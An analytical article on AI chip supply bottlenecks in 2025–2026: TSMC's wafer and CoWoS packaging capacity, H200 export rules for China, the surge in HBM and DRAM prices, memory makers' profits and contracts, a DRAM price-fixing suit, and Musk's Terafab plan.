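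TSMC is restrained only relative to the memory makers, since it is also collecting a quasi-rent, but more slowly. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 56.1 percent in 2024 to 59.9 percent in 2025. It reached 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5 percent a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in TSMC's supply chain took the October earnings call as a sign that the company is using its bargaining power more openly.

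TSMC plans to raise wafer prices again in 2027, by about 10 percent, including for older processes, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*. A company spokesperson called the decision "not opportunistic". Tom's Hardware reports an increase of 5 to 10 percent for advanced processes. For packaging, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report of a 10 to 20 percent rise, which TSMC has not confirmed. If wafer prices rose by 10 percent and packaging prices by 20 percent, the designers' component bill would be about 4.5 percent higher than at 2025 prices, which is far too small an increase to eliminate the queue.

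### How Epoch AI measured who gets what

TSMC does not publish each customer's share of its capacity, so outsiders have to estimate it from finished chips. Epoch AI did this for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

It begins with estimates of how many chips of each type the four companies sold, drawn largely from their revenue. Since TSMC finishes the processor wafers about ten weeks before a chip is sold and packages the chip about eight weeks before, Epoch moves the sales back in time accordingly. It then adds chips that used up capacity without producing revenue in the period, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that NVIDIA wrote off in 2025. The next step turns chips into wafers:

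processor wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

A *die* is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the fraction that works. For a chip that uses two dies, the formula is based on pairs of dies. Packaging yield appears in both lines because a failed package ruins the good die inside it. In an invented example with 30 pairs of dies on each wafer, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 95 percent, a million chips would need about 50,000 processor wafers.

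Epoch then estimates the total supply. For wafers, it divides TSMC's reported revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025 TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. If TSMC has 90 percent of world capacity, the world made about 445,000. Packaging is harder to estimate because TSMC publishes no figures for it, so Epoch draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year.

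The four designers took 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS output in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83 percent in the second quarter as TSMC expanded, and was 86 and 84 percent in the next two. NVIDIA took about 58 percent in 2025.

Epoch AI's announcement of the data puts the four's share of leading-edge processor wafers at about 11 percent, while its method notes put it at 7.1 percent for 2024 and about 10 percent for 2025. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which assumes that wafers are made 16 weeks before a chip ships, is about 12 percent. These differences do not affect the main finding.

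Each packaging share is one estimate divided by another, and the shares are least certain for the periods when packaging was scarcest. For the first quarter of 2025, many of Epoch's simulations put demand above supply, which is impossible, so the 99 percent figure means roughly "nearly all". Epoch's totals agree with other analysts'. Epoch estimates that NVIDIA used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000, though the two may rely on some of the same industry sources.

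The quarterly average can also hide a shortage of one version of CoWoS, because TSMC sells more than one. The older version connects the chips through a single large sheet of silicon, while the newer CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges, which make larger packages practical. In mid-2025 the industry reported spare stock of the older version, while CoWoS-L, which NVIDIA's Blackwell chips need, remained in short supply.

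### Why wafers were easier to get, and why that is changing

AI firms could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, but almost all CoWoS packaging output already went into AI chips. The four designers used a tenth of the world's wafers, so making 50 percent more chips would take another 5 percent of wafer output, or about one in 18 of the wafers that went to everyone else. They also used 98 percent of the packaging, so the same increase would take another 49 percent of packaging output, when other customers had only 2 percent. The designers could not get more than that at any price until TSMC built new lines.

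But the total for all leading-edge wafers combines processes that differ in supply and in who buys them. Blackwell uses wafers from the 5 nm family, while Rubin needs 3 nm wafers, and Apple has been the largest buyer of those. Epoch thinks Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. The supply is also smaller. Epoch estimates that about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers were made worldwide in 2025, against 2.4 million in the 5 nm family. Using Patel's figure of 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips, ten gigawatts would take 550,000 wafers, or 39 percent of 2025 world output. Phone makers will free some 3 nm capacity as they move to 2 nm, but according to Chen, 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply by September 2026. Once AI firms hold a large share of 3 nm capacity, they increasingly have to outbid one another.

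TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. New plants in Tainan are due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. The second Arizona plant should start in the third quarter of 2027, and a Japanese plant should follow in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers and shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. This is quicker than building plants, but each converted tool slightly reduces 5 nm capacity.

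TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is a record $60 billion to $64 billion, about 35 percent of the year's expected revenue. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that the company had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September. To meet the budget, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, up from $13.84 billion in the third. TSMC says it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion for 2027. TSMC also forecasts that the higher cost of running plants outside Taiwan will reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in later years.

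### How fast packaging can grow

TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Estimates for later years come from analysts, newspapers and people at suppliers. The only figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Taiwanese report. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) repeats market rumours.

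| Period | Wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | over 130,000 | Asianet Newsable |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2027 | 227,000 | Tom's Hardware |
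| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Some of the disagreement may come from mixing year-end capacity with averages for the year, which differ a lot when output grows this fast. The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 227,000 at the end of 2027, it averages about 178,000, which almost matches that demand. If it rises from 106,000 to 200,000, it averages 153,000, and TSMC falls about 15 percent short.

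Growth in wafers per month also overstates growth in finished packages, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC measures them in multiples of the 26 by 33 millimetre rectangle that a lithography machine prints in one exposure. It now mass-produces packages five times that area and is developing ones of nine and fourteen times. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size, 9 of the nine-times size or 5 of the fourteen-times size, and its round edge wastes some of that space. Each larger package holds more computing power, which offsets part of the drop in package count. TSMC is also working on a method called CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

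Newer chips also take longer to test, so the same equipment handles fewer of them a day. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

The equipment for new lines is scarce. Delivery used to take three to six months and now takes as long as eight, and Chen gives at least seven to nine. A whole new plant takes three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), so TSMC can add capacity much sooner in an existing building. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment across the whole company as it had first estimated, said Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer. This suggests that it had underestimated demand by nearly half. TSMC now reportedly orders tools at existing prices, without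 bargaining, to get them on time.

### What other companies can take over

TSMC's overflow work, mostly packaging, is going to other companies. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of the 26 million high-end accelerators it forecasts for 2027, which leaves about 3.7 million for others. Two contract packagers, ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, will take on much of the work for server processors, such as AMD's Venice and NVIDIA's Vera, which frees capacity at TSMC for accelerators. Combined demand for their CoWoS-like packaging should reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026 and about a fifth of demand at TSMC. By the end of 2027, ASE should be able to handle 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000.

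Intel offers a closer substitute. Its EMIB method sets small silicon bridges into the board beneath the chips, which avoids the large silicon sheet and costs less for very big packages. Amazon plans to use it for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. Switching takes this long because designers have to plan for a packaging method while they are still laying out the chip. Wei says that no other company makes packages as large as TSMC's in volume, though he has an interest in saying so. The Amazon and Google chips will test his claim.

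GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, signed a five-year contract worth $2 billion in October 2026 to make the silicon layers for CoWoS in the United States, with output rising from the first half of 2028. The layers carry only wiring, so an older plant can print them. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018 and cannot make the processors that sit on top of these layers.

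None of the outside packagers reduces the need for TSMC's processor wafers, so TSMC has little reason to worry about them. A designer that gets its packaging from Amkor can finish more chips and will want more wafers to put in them. Losing wafer orders would hurt TSMC much more, but its only rivals there are Samsung and Intel. Epoch assumes that Samsung and all other manufacturers besides TSMC have 5 to 15 percent of world capacity at 5 nm and below. Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 to make chips for Tesla in Texas, so at least some large customers are willing to try it. Intel still buys some of its own most advanced chips from TSMC. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that Wei told reporters in June that his South Korean competitor had spent the past twenty years aiming to catch up within ten, and called the idea "totally a pipe dream".

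TSMC's price rises may help both rivals slightly, since they can charge more and still undercut TSMC. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes industry discussion of this for Intel. But neither rival can make a chip designed for TSMC's process. Designers have to choose a manufacturer years ahead, so a shortage in 2026 mostly affects where they place chips for 2028 and later.

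### The condition on selling H200 chips to China

The American government has also tried to influence who gets TSMC's capacity. NVIDIA's H200 is two generations behind Rubin, but TSMC makes it with 5 nm-family wafers and CoWoS packaging, which American customers also want. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, replaced a presumption of refusal for sales of such chips to China with a review of each application (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

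An exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that foundry capacity "that would otherwise be used" for similar or better chips for American users will not go to the Chinese order. Its exports may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves.

The capacity condition is hard to check. When a plant is full, a wafer of H200s displaces a wafer of something else, and whether American customers would have used the displaced chips depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made. On a strict reading, the condition would rule out almost any new production for China. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using its data on component use to test compliance. The data can show how much capacity a given number of H200s takes, but not who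 would otherwise have used it.

Chips that NVIDIA already holds in stock are an easier case, because the capacity to make them has already been used and selling them to China would not reduce any other customer's allocation. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. At roughly 29 chips per packaging wafer, they had used about 24,000 wafers, slightly under 4 percent of TSMC's CoWoS output that year. The condition also applies only to foundry capacity, although high-bandwidth memory was by then the scarcer input. Only the rule against delaying American orders protects the memory supply, and only indirectly.

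In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow the sales to China, which the government otherwise restricts on security grounds, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxed imports instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. On 14 January 2026, after an investigation under a national security law, the White House put a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in this performance class, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chips imported for American data centres or other parts of the domestic supply chain are exempt. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* interprets the rule and the tariff together as carrying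 out Trump's promise.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. In August it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

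NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The full tariff on all of those sales would have brought the government about $600 million. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and expected no such sales in the current quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

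About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for China's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Most of them cannot have been part of the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, barely more than the $3,480 that Epoch AI estimates for the components alone.

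The January rule still allows NVIDIA to apply for licences, but while NVIDIA ships nothing, the capacity condition has no practical effect and the tariff on these sales raises no money. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington also moved on 16 November to limit chip sales to data centres abroad that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

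## High-bandwidth memory and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

When demand outran supply, memory makers raised prices quarter after quarter, a course that TSMC ruled out. By the autumn of 2026 ordinary memory cost about five times what it had a year before. AI companies had caused most of the extra demand, but makers of phones, PCs and games consoles paid more too, because high-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory start out on the same kind of production line.

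### How HBM is made

DRAM, the common kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the wiring. Manufacturers print billions of these capacitor-transistor cells on a wafer, cut the wafer into dies and mount the dies on a circuit board a few centimetres from the processor. A module of DDR5, the standard type in PCs and servers, sends data to the processor over 64 wires.

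HBM uses the same memory cells as ordinary DRAM but has far more data wires. The maker etches thousands of holes through each die, each a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, fills them with copper, and grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die that routes the data. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires, and an HBM4 stack, which makers began selling in volume in 2026, has 2,048. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many, so the stacks must sit beside the processor in a package such as TSMC's.

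Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits, and that HBM4 would take more. Part of the reason is space. The holes and the circuits that drive so many wires make an HBM die roughly twice the size of an ordinary die of the same capacity. The rest is waste, since one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers goes on correctly 98 percent of the time, only 78 percent of stacks work (0.98¹²). If each wafer also yields 15 percent fewer good dies than a wafer of ordinary memory, the wafers needed per gigabyte come to

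2 ÷ (0.78 × 0.85) ≈ 3

times as many. These yields are invented, because makers keep theirs secret, but real ones of about this size would explain Micron's figure.

### How AI demand reached phones and PCs

Suppose memory makers process 100 wafers a month, and each wafer can hold one unit of ordinary memory or a third of a unit of HBM. They use 10 wafers for HBM and 90 for ordinary memory, with 40 units going to servers and 50 to phones and PCs. If they move 10 more wafers to HBM, they gain 3.3 units of HBM and lose 10 units of ordinary memory. If servers still take 40 units, phones and PCs get 40 instead of 50, a cut of 20 percent.

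A small cut in supply can raise the price a lot, because a phone is useless without memory and its maker will pay far more rather than leave it out. If a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by only 0.3 percent, the price has to double before buyers give up 20 percent. If servers also want five more units of ordinary memory, phones and PCs lose 30 percent and the price more than triples. In reality, memory makers also increased their total output in 2026, so much of the price rise came from demand growing faster than supply rather than from a cut.

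The research firm TrendForce tracks the prices that large buyers agree with memory makers each quarter. In January 2026 it expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 55 to 60 percent that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). A month later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90 to 95 percent. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) later showed that the actual increase was slightly higher. Forecasts for the next three quarters appear in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

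| Quarter | Rise in ordinary DRAM contract prices | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 148 |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 288 |
| Q2 2026 (forecast) | 58–63% | 463 |
| Q3 2026 (forecast) | 13–18% | 535 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 10–15% | 601 |

The price levels use the middle of each range, so they are approximate.

Prices rose even for products whose own demand was weak. Graphics memory became more expensive at the start of 2026 despite disappointing sales of graphics cards, because its makers could use similar production lines for DDR5. In the second quarter the price of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, rose by at least 70 to 75 percent, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). By the fourth quarter phone makers were cutting production and PC brands were fitting smaller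 drives to save money, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢* (2026). Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo raised the prices of their consoles, which normally get cheaper with age, according to VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers’ attempt to dismiss lawsuit*.

Samsung both sells memory chips and uses them in its own products. Its phone and appliance division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, its second loss in a row, and Qazinform's *Samsung's Q3 net profit surges sixfold on booming AI chip demand* (2026) gives component prices as one reason.

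### What the AI companies pay

The four large American designers' share of the world's HBM rose sharply in the first quarter of 2025, and they took nearly all of it in the second half of the year, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's share alone rose from roughly 45 percent at the start of 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025. Its chips needed more memory, with 288 gigabytes in the B300 compared with 141 in the older H200. American controls also closed the market to Chinese buyers, just after Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024.

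Epoch AI uses the same method for HBM as for packaging, and its figures for single quarters have the same weakness. But its finding for the last quarter of 2024, the quarter before the controls, fits other reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling. Epoch AI found that buyers outside the four took about 38 percent of HBM that quarter.

The four designers' component spending grew by $30 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that. This helped bring HBM to two thirds of their component cost. These figures stop before the steepest price rises. They also leave out the ordinary memory in the servers around the accelerators, and the price of that memory rose most in 2026.

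HBM prices follow more slowly because makers and buyers settle them about a year ahead. A wafer yields three times as many gigabytes of ordinary memory as of HBM, so HBM earns a maker more only if its price per gigabyte is over three times as high, plus enough to cover the cost of stacking. Ordinary memory became more profitable than HBM during 2026. SK Hynix expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the gap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), and 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, reports the same of Micron. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would contain $6,900 to $12,700 of HBM4.

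NVIDIA is passing on some of its higher costs. Bloomberg reported that the company would raise the prices of its AI servers by more than 15 percent, according to a summary in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi opens lower as Nvidia earnings loom*. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75 percent, so its costs are about a quarter of the price, and a 15 percent price rise would cover a 60 percent rise in those costs.

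Cloud companies may be paying more of the rent than anyone else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the large cloud firms' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grows by 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027. For every $100 the firms spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027, while their spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. They seem unlikely to spend less on processors, buildings and power in 2027 than in 2026, so TrendForce is probably overestimating memory's share or underestimating total spending.

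### Profits as a measure of rent

SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, against 11.4 trillion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). The other two makers did nearly as well or slightly better by margin:

| Maker | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin | Margin a year earlier |
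|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | $78 billion | $62 billion | 80% | 47% |
| Samsung (chip division) | $110 billion | $80 billion | 72% | 21% |
| Micron | $54 billion | $44 billion | 81% | 32% |

Samsung's figures come from The Tribune's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit* (2026), and those for the year before come from Samsung (2025). They include its foundry, so the margin on memory alone is probably higher. Micron's figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) and cover the quarter that ended on 3 September.

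By a rough estimate, 64 trillion won (about $48 billion) of SK Hynix's profit for the quarter was rent. Its revenue rose by about 80 trillion won from a year before, while its costs rose by about 8 trillion, to 21.3 trillion. SK Hynix (2025) called the third quarter of 2025, when its margin was 47 percent, its best ever, so that margin was evidently enough to keep it producing and expanding. At that margin, costs of 21.3 trillion won would have brought in a profit of about 19 trillion, and the estimate counts the rest of the profit as rent.

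Some of the extra profit arguably makes up for bad years. SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*, and nearly 8 trillion over the whole year, when a glut had pushed prices below cost. Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion that year. But the extra profit from one quarter of 2026 was about eight times SK Hynix's loss for 2023.

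### Long contracts and the buyers without them

Large customers have responded by booking memory years ahead. By October 2026 SK Hynix had long-term agreements with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. The agreements typically run for five years and together cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including volumes still under negotiation, the company says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. Samsung has agreements with 10 customers, is talking to 10 more, and wants commitments for 60 to 70 percent of its capacity through 2030. It has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027.

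The contracts also set a range within which prices can move. According to 聯合新聞網, the range kept some server memory prices from rising as fast as the market in the fourth quarter. Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026), citing TrendForce, says price limits in long-term contracts cover nearly half of memory purchases.

Buyers without contracts absorb any shortfall. If contracts cover half of a maker's output and it produces 5 percent less than planned, the other buyers get 10 percent less. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. This forecast probably refers to what is left for buyers without contracts, such as firms that assemble PC memory modules. It cannot be true of total output, since SK Hynix shipped about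 10 percent more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second. A new designer of AI chips is in a worse position, because it needs HBM specifically, and SK Hynix and Samsung have little or none to offer for 2027.

Epoch AI reports that some customers have offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and even to cover the cost of its EUV machines. SK Hynix hardly needs the money. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders in 2026, partly from a one-off gain on its stake in the flash-memory maker Kioxia, and to spend at least 40 trillion on capacity. The customers want first claim on the output. A small firm cannot make such an offer, so it would get nothing from a new line until the sponsor had taken what it wanted.

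### How soon new plants will open

These profits are quasi-rent if new capacity can eventually compete them away, and the makers are adding capacity. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to make DRAM at its M15X plant in Cheongju, at a cost of over 20 trillion won. It began installing equipment in late 2025 (TrendForce, 2025). *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the plant should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Going from decision to full output would then take more than two and a half years, even though the company hurried.

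The next openings are at Yongin, where SK Hynix has planned its first clean room for 2027, and in Idaho, where Micron said at the end of 2025 that it expected its first wafers in mid-2027. Micron has since increased its building budget, but mostly for clean rooms that will be available from late 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). In June 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix announced a plan to invest 800 trillion won ($599 billion) in a new chip centre in south-western Korea. Some analysts doubt that it will pay off, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Samsung tiếp tục lập kỷ lục lợi nhuận* (2026), and it will probably add little supply before the 2030s.

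Until those plants open, high prices increase the supply of memory only slightly. DRAM makers' combined revenue rose from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a 3.6-fold increase. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about the same factor, which implies that volume barely grew. Actual volume growth was somewhat larger, because prices rose less for HBM and for memory under price limits, but the supply elasticity over less than a year is clearly far below one.

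The makers are also spending modestly relative to their profits. SK Hynix's capacity budget for 2026 is about half of its operating profit in one quarter, and Samsung's 76.8 trillion won for chips is less than three months of its chip division's profit. Clean rooms and EUV machines take time to get, even with a larger budget. But large makers also have a reason to hold back that small ones lack.

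Suppose again that buyers cut purchases by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. In a market of 100 units, a maker that sells 30 units and adds one more pushes the price down by about 3.3 percent. The lower price on its existing 30 units cancels the revenue from the extra one, so its revenue stays about the same while its costs rise. A maker that sells 5 units loses only about a sixth of a unit's revenue on its existing sales and keeps most of the gain. Over several years buyers can adapt more, so expansion is more profitable than in this example, and a maker that never builds will lose customers to one that does.

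CXMT, founded in Hefei in 2016 and now the largest DRAM maker in China, is the obvious candidate among small makers to expand. It had around 5 percent of the world market in 2025 and applied at the end of that year to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange. American export rules keep it from buying the newest equipment, and it came to HBM years after the Korean makers. It can still affect prices without catching up, because ordinary memory is a standard product, and a Chinese phone that uses CXMT memory leaves a Samsung chip for another buyer. Investors seem to take the threat seriously, and Mint's *AI chip shortage could worsen in 2027* (2026) lists Chinese competition among the worries that have weighed on chip shares.

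### The price-fixing suit

Large makers can hold back output in parallel without an agreement, and an American court now has to decide whether Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had one. In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses sued the three companies, alleging that since October 2022 they had together cut production, moved to HBM and dropped older types of memory. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. She compared the alleged conduct to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). Her ruling means only that the claims are plausible enough to proceed. The companies say that each made its own rational choices. Their answers are due by 7 December, and the first case conference is on 12 January 2027.

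Buyers have lost on similar arguments before. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Dodge DRAM Price Fixing Lawsuit* (2022) reported that a federal appeals court threw out a suit over production cuts from 2016 to 2018, finding that "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior" was the more likely explanation. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, explains that the plaintiffs in the new suit use HBM as evidence of the agreement that courts did not see in the cuts alone. They say that the makers signed long contracts for HBM but refused them for ordinary DRAM, though a firm worried about a glut should have welcomed them. That is a good argument about 2025, but by late 2026 the makers were signing such contracts with cloud companies, and in phone memory Samsung had raised prices in one steep step while SK Hynix planned smaller ones, which looks more like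 separate decisions.

Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. No competition authority appears to have opened a case over current prices. South Korean prosecutors are, however, investigating companies that supply the memory makers. In July 2026 they searched the Korean offices of Montage, Renesas and Rambus on suspicion that the three had fixed the prices of the small chips that manage data between processor and memory, according to 김 (2026), in *檢, 삼성·SK하이닉스에 반도체 부품 공급하는 ‘몬타지’ 등 압수수색*.

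### How long the shortage can last

SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue through 2030 and says that customers want twice as much HBM as it can supply. Samsung expects memory to stay short through 2027 and possibly into 2028. TrendForce forecasts price rises of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, shrinking to between zero and 5 percent a quarter in the second half of the year. Counterpoint Research expects prices to settle around the middle of 2027. Even if price rises slow as forecast, memory would still cost at least about six times its 2025 price.

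Past memory booms ended abruptly. SK Hynix's operating profit fell from about 6.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2018 to about 0.2 trillion five quarters later. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, argues that memory is, for now, becoming a contracted business limited by supply. The new agreements make another abrupt downturn less likely, but they have not yet been tested by a fall in prices, when customers could buy more cheaply elsewhere and would have strong reason to renegotiate.

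Some evidence about demand also supports the sceptics. A shortage of server processors slowed assembly in the first half of 2026, and American cloud companies accumulated memory they could not yet use, according to TrendForce (2026). They kept buying to prepare for the shortage they expected in 2027. Some of the demand that SK Hynix counts may therefore be stock-building, or orders inflated in the hope of a larger allocation, and could disappear before any new plant opens. SK Hynix says it checks customers' finances and their supplies of other parts before it decides how much to build.

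Investors are skeptical. SK Hynix's shares jumped 11 percent on the day of its October results but were still down just over half from their mid-year peak, and the company had just postponed the stock-market listing of Solidigm, its American storage business. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than it had forecast if the large American technology companies cut their spending on AI.

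## Terafab, an attempt to enter chipmaking from outside

Most large buyers have responded to the shortages by signing long-term contracts or offering to pay for a supplier's new production lines, but Elon Musk wants to make the chips himself. In March 2026 he launched Terafab, a joint venture between two companies he runs, the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Neither has run a chip factory, but the venture plans to make processors and memory and package them together on one site in Texas.

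### Why Musk wants his own plant

Musk had raised the idea at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, where he said that even his suppliers' best-case output was "still not enough" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the only answer*). Tesla needs processors for cars and humanoid robots. SpaceX needs them for xAI, the AI developer it bought in February 2026, and for the data centres it hopes to put on satellites. At the launch, Musk estimated that the world makes about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, or 2 percent of what his companies will eventually want (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*).

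Musk blames the caution of the existing makers. In remarks quoted by the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, he said that Samsung, TSMC and Micron have a maximum rate at which they are "comfortable expanding", and that this rate is much lower than he would like. By building the plant himself, Musk would take on the risk of a glut, which the makers prefer to avoid.

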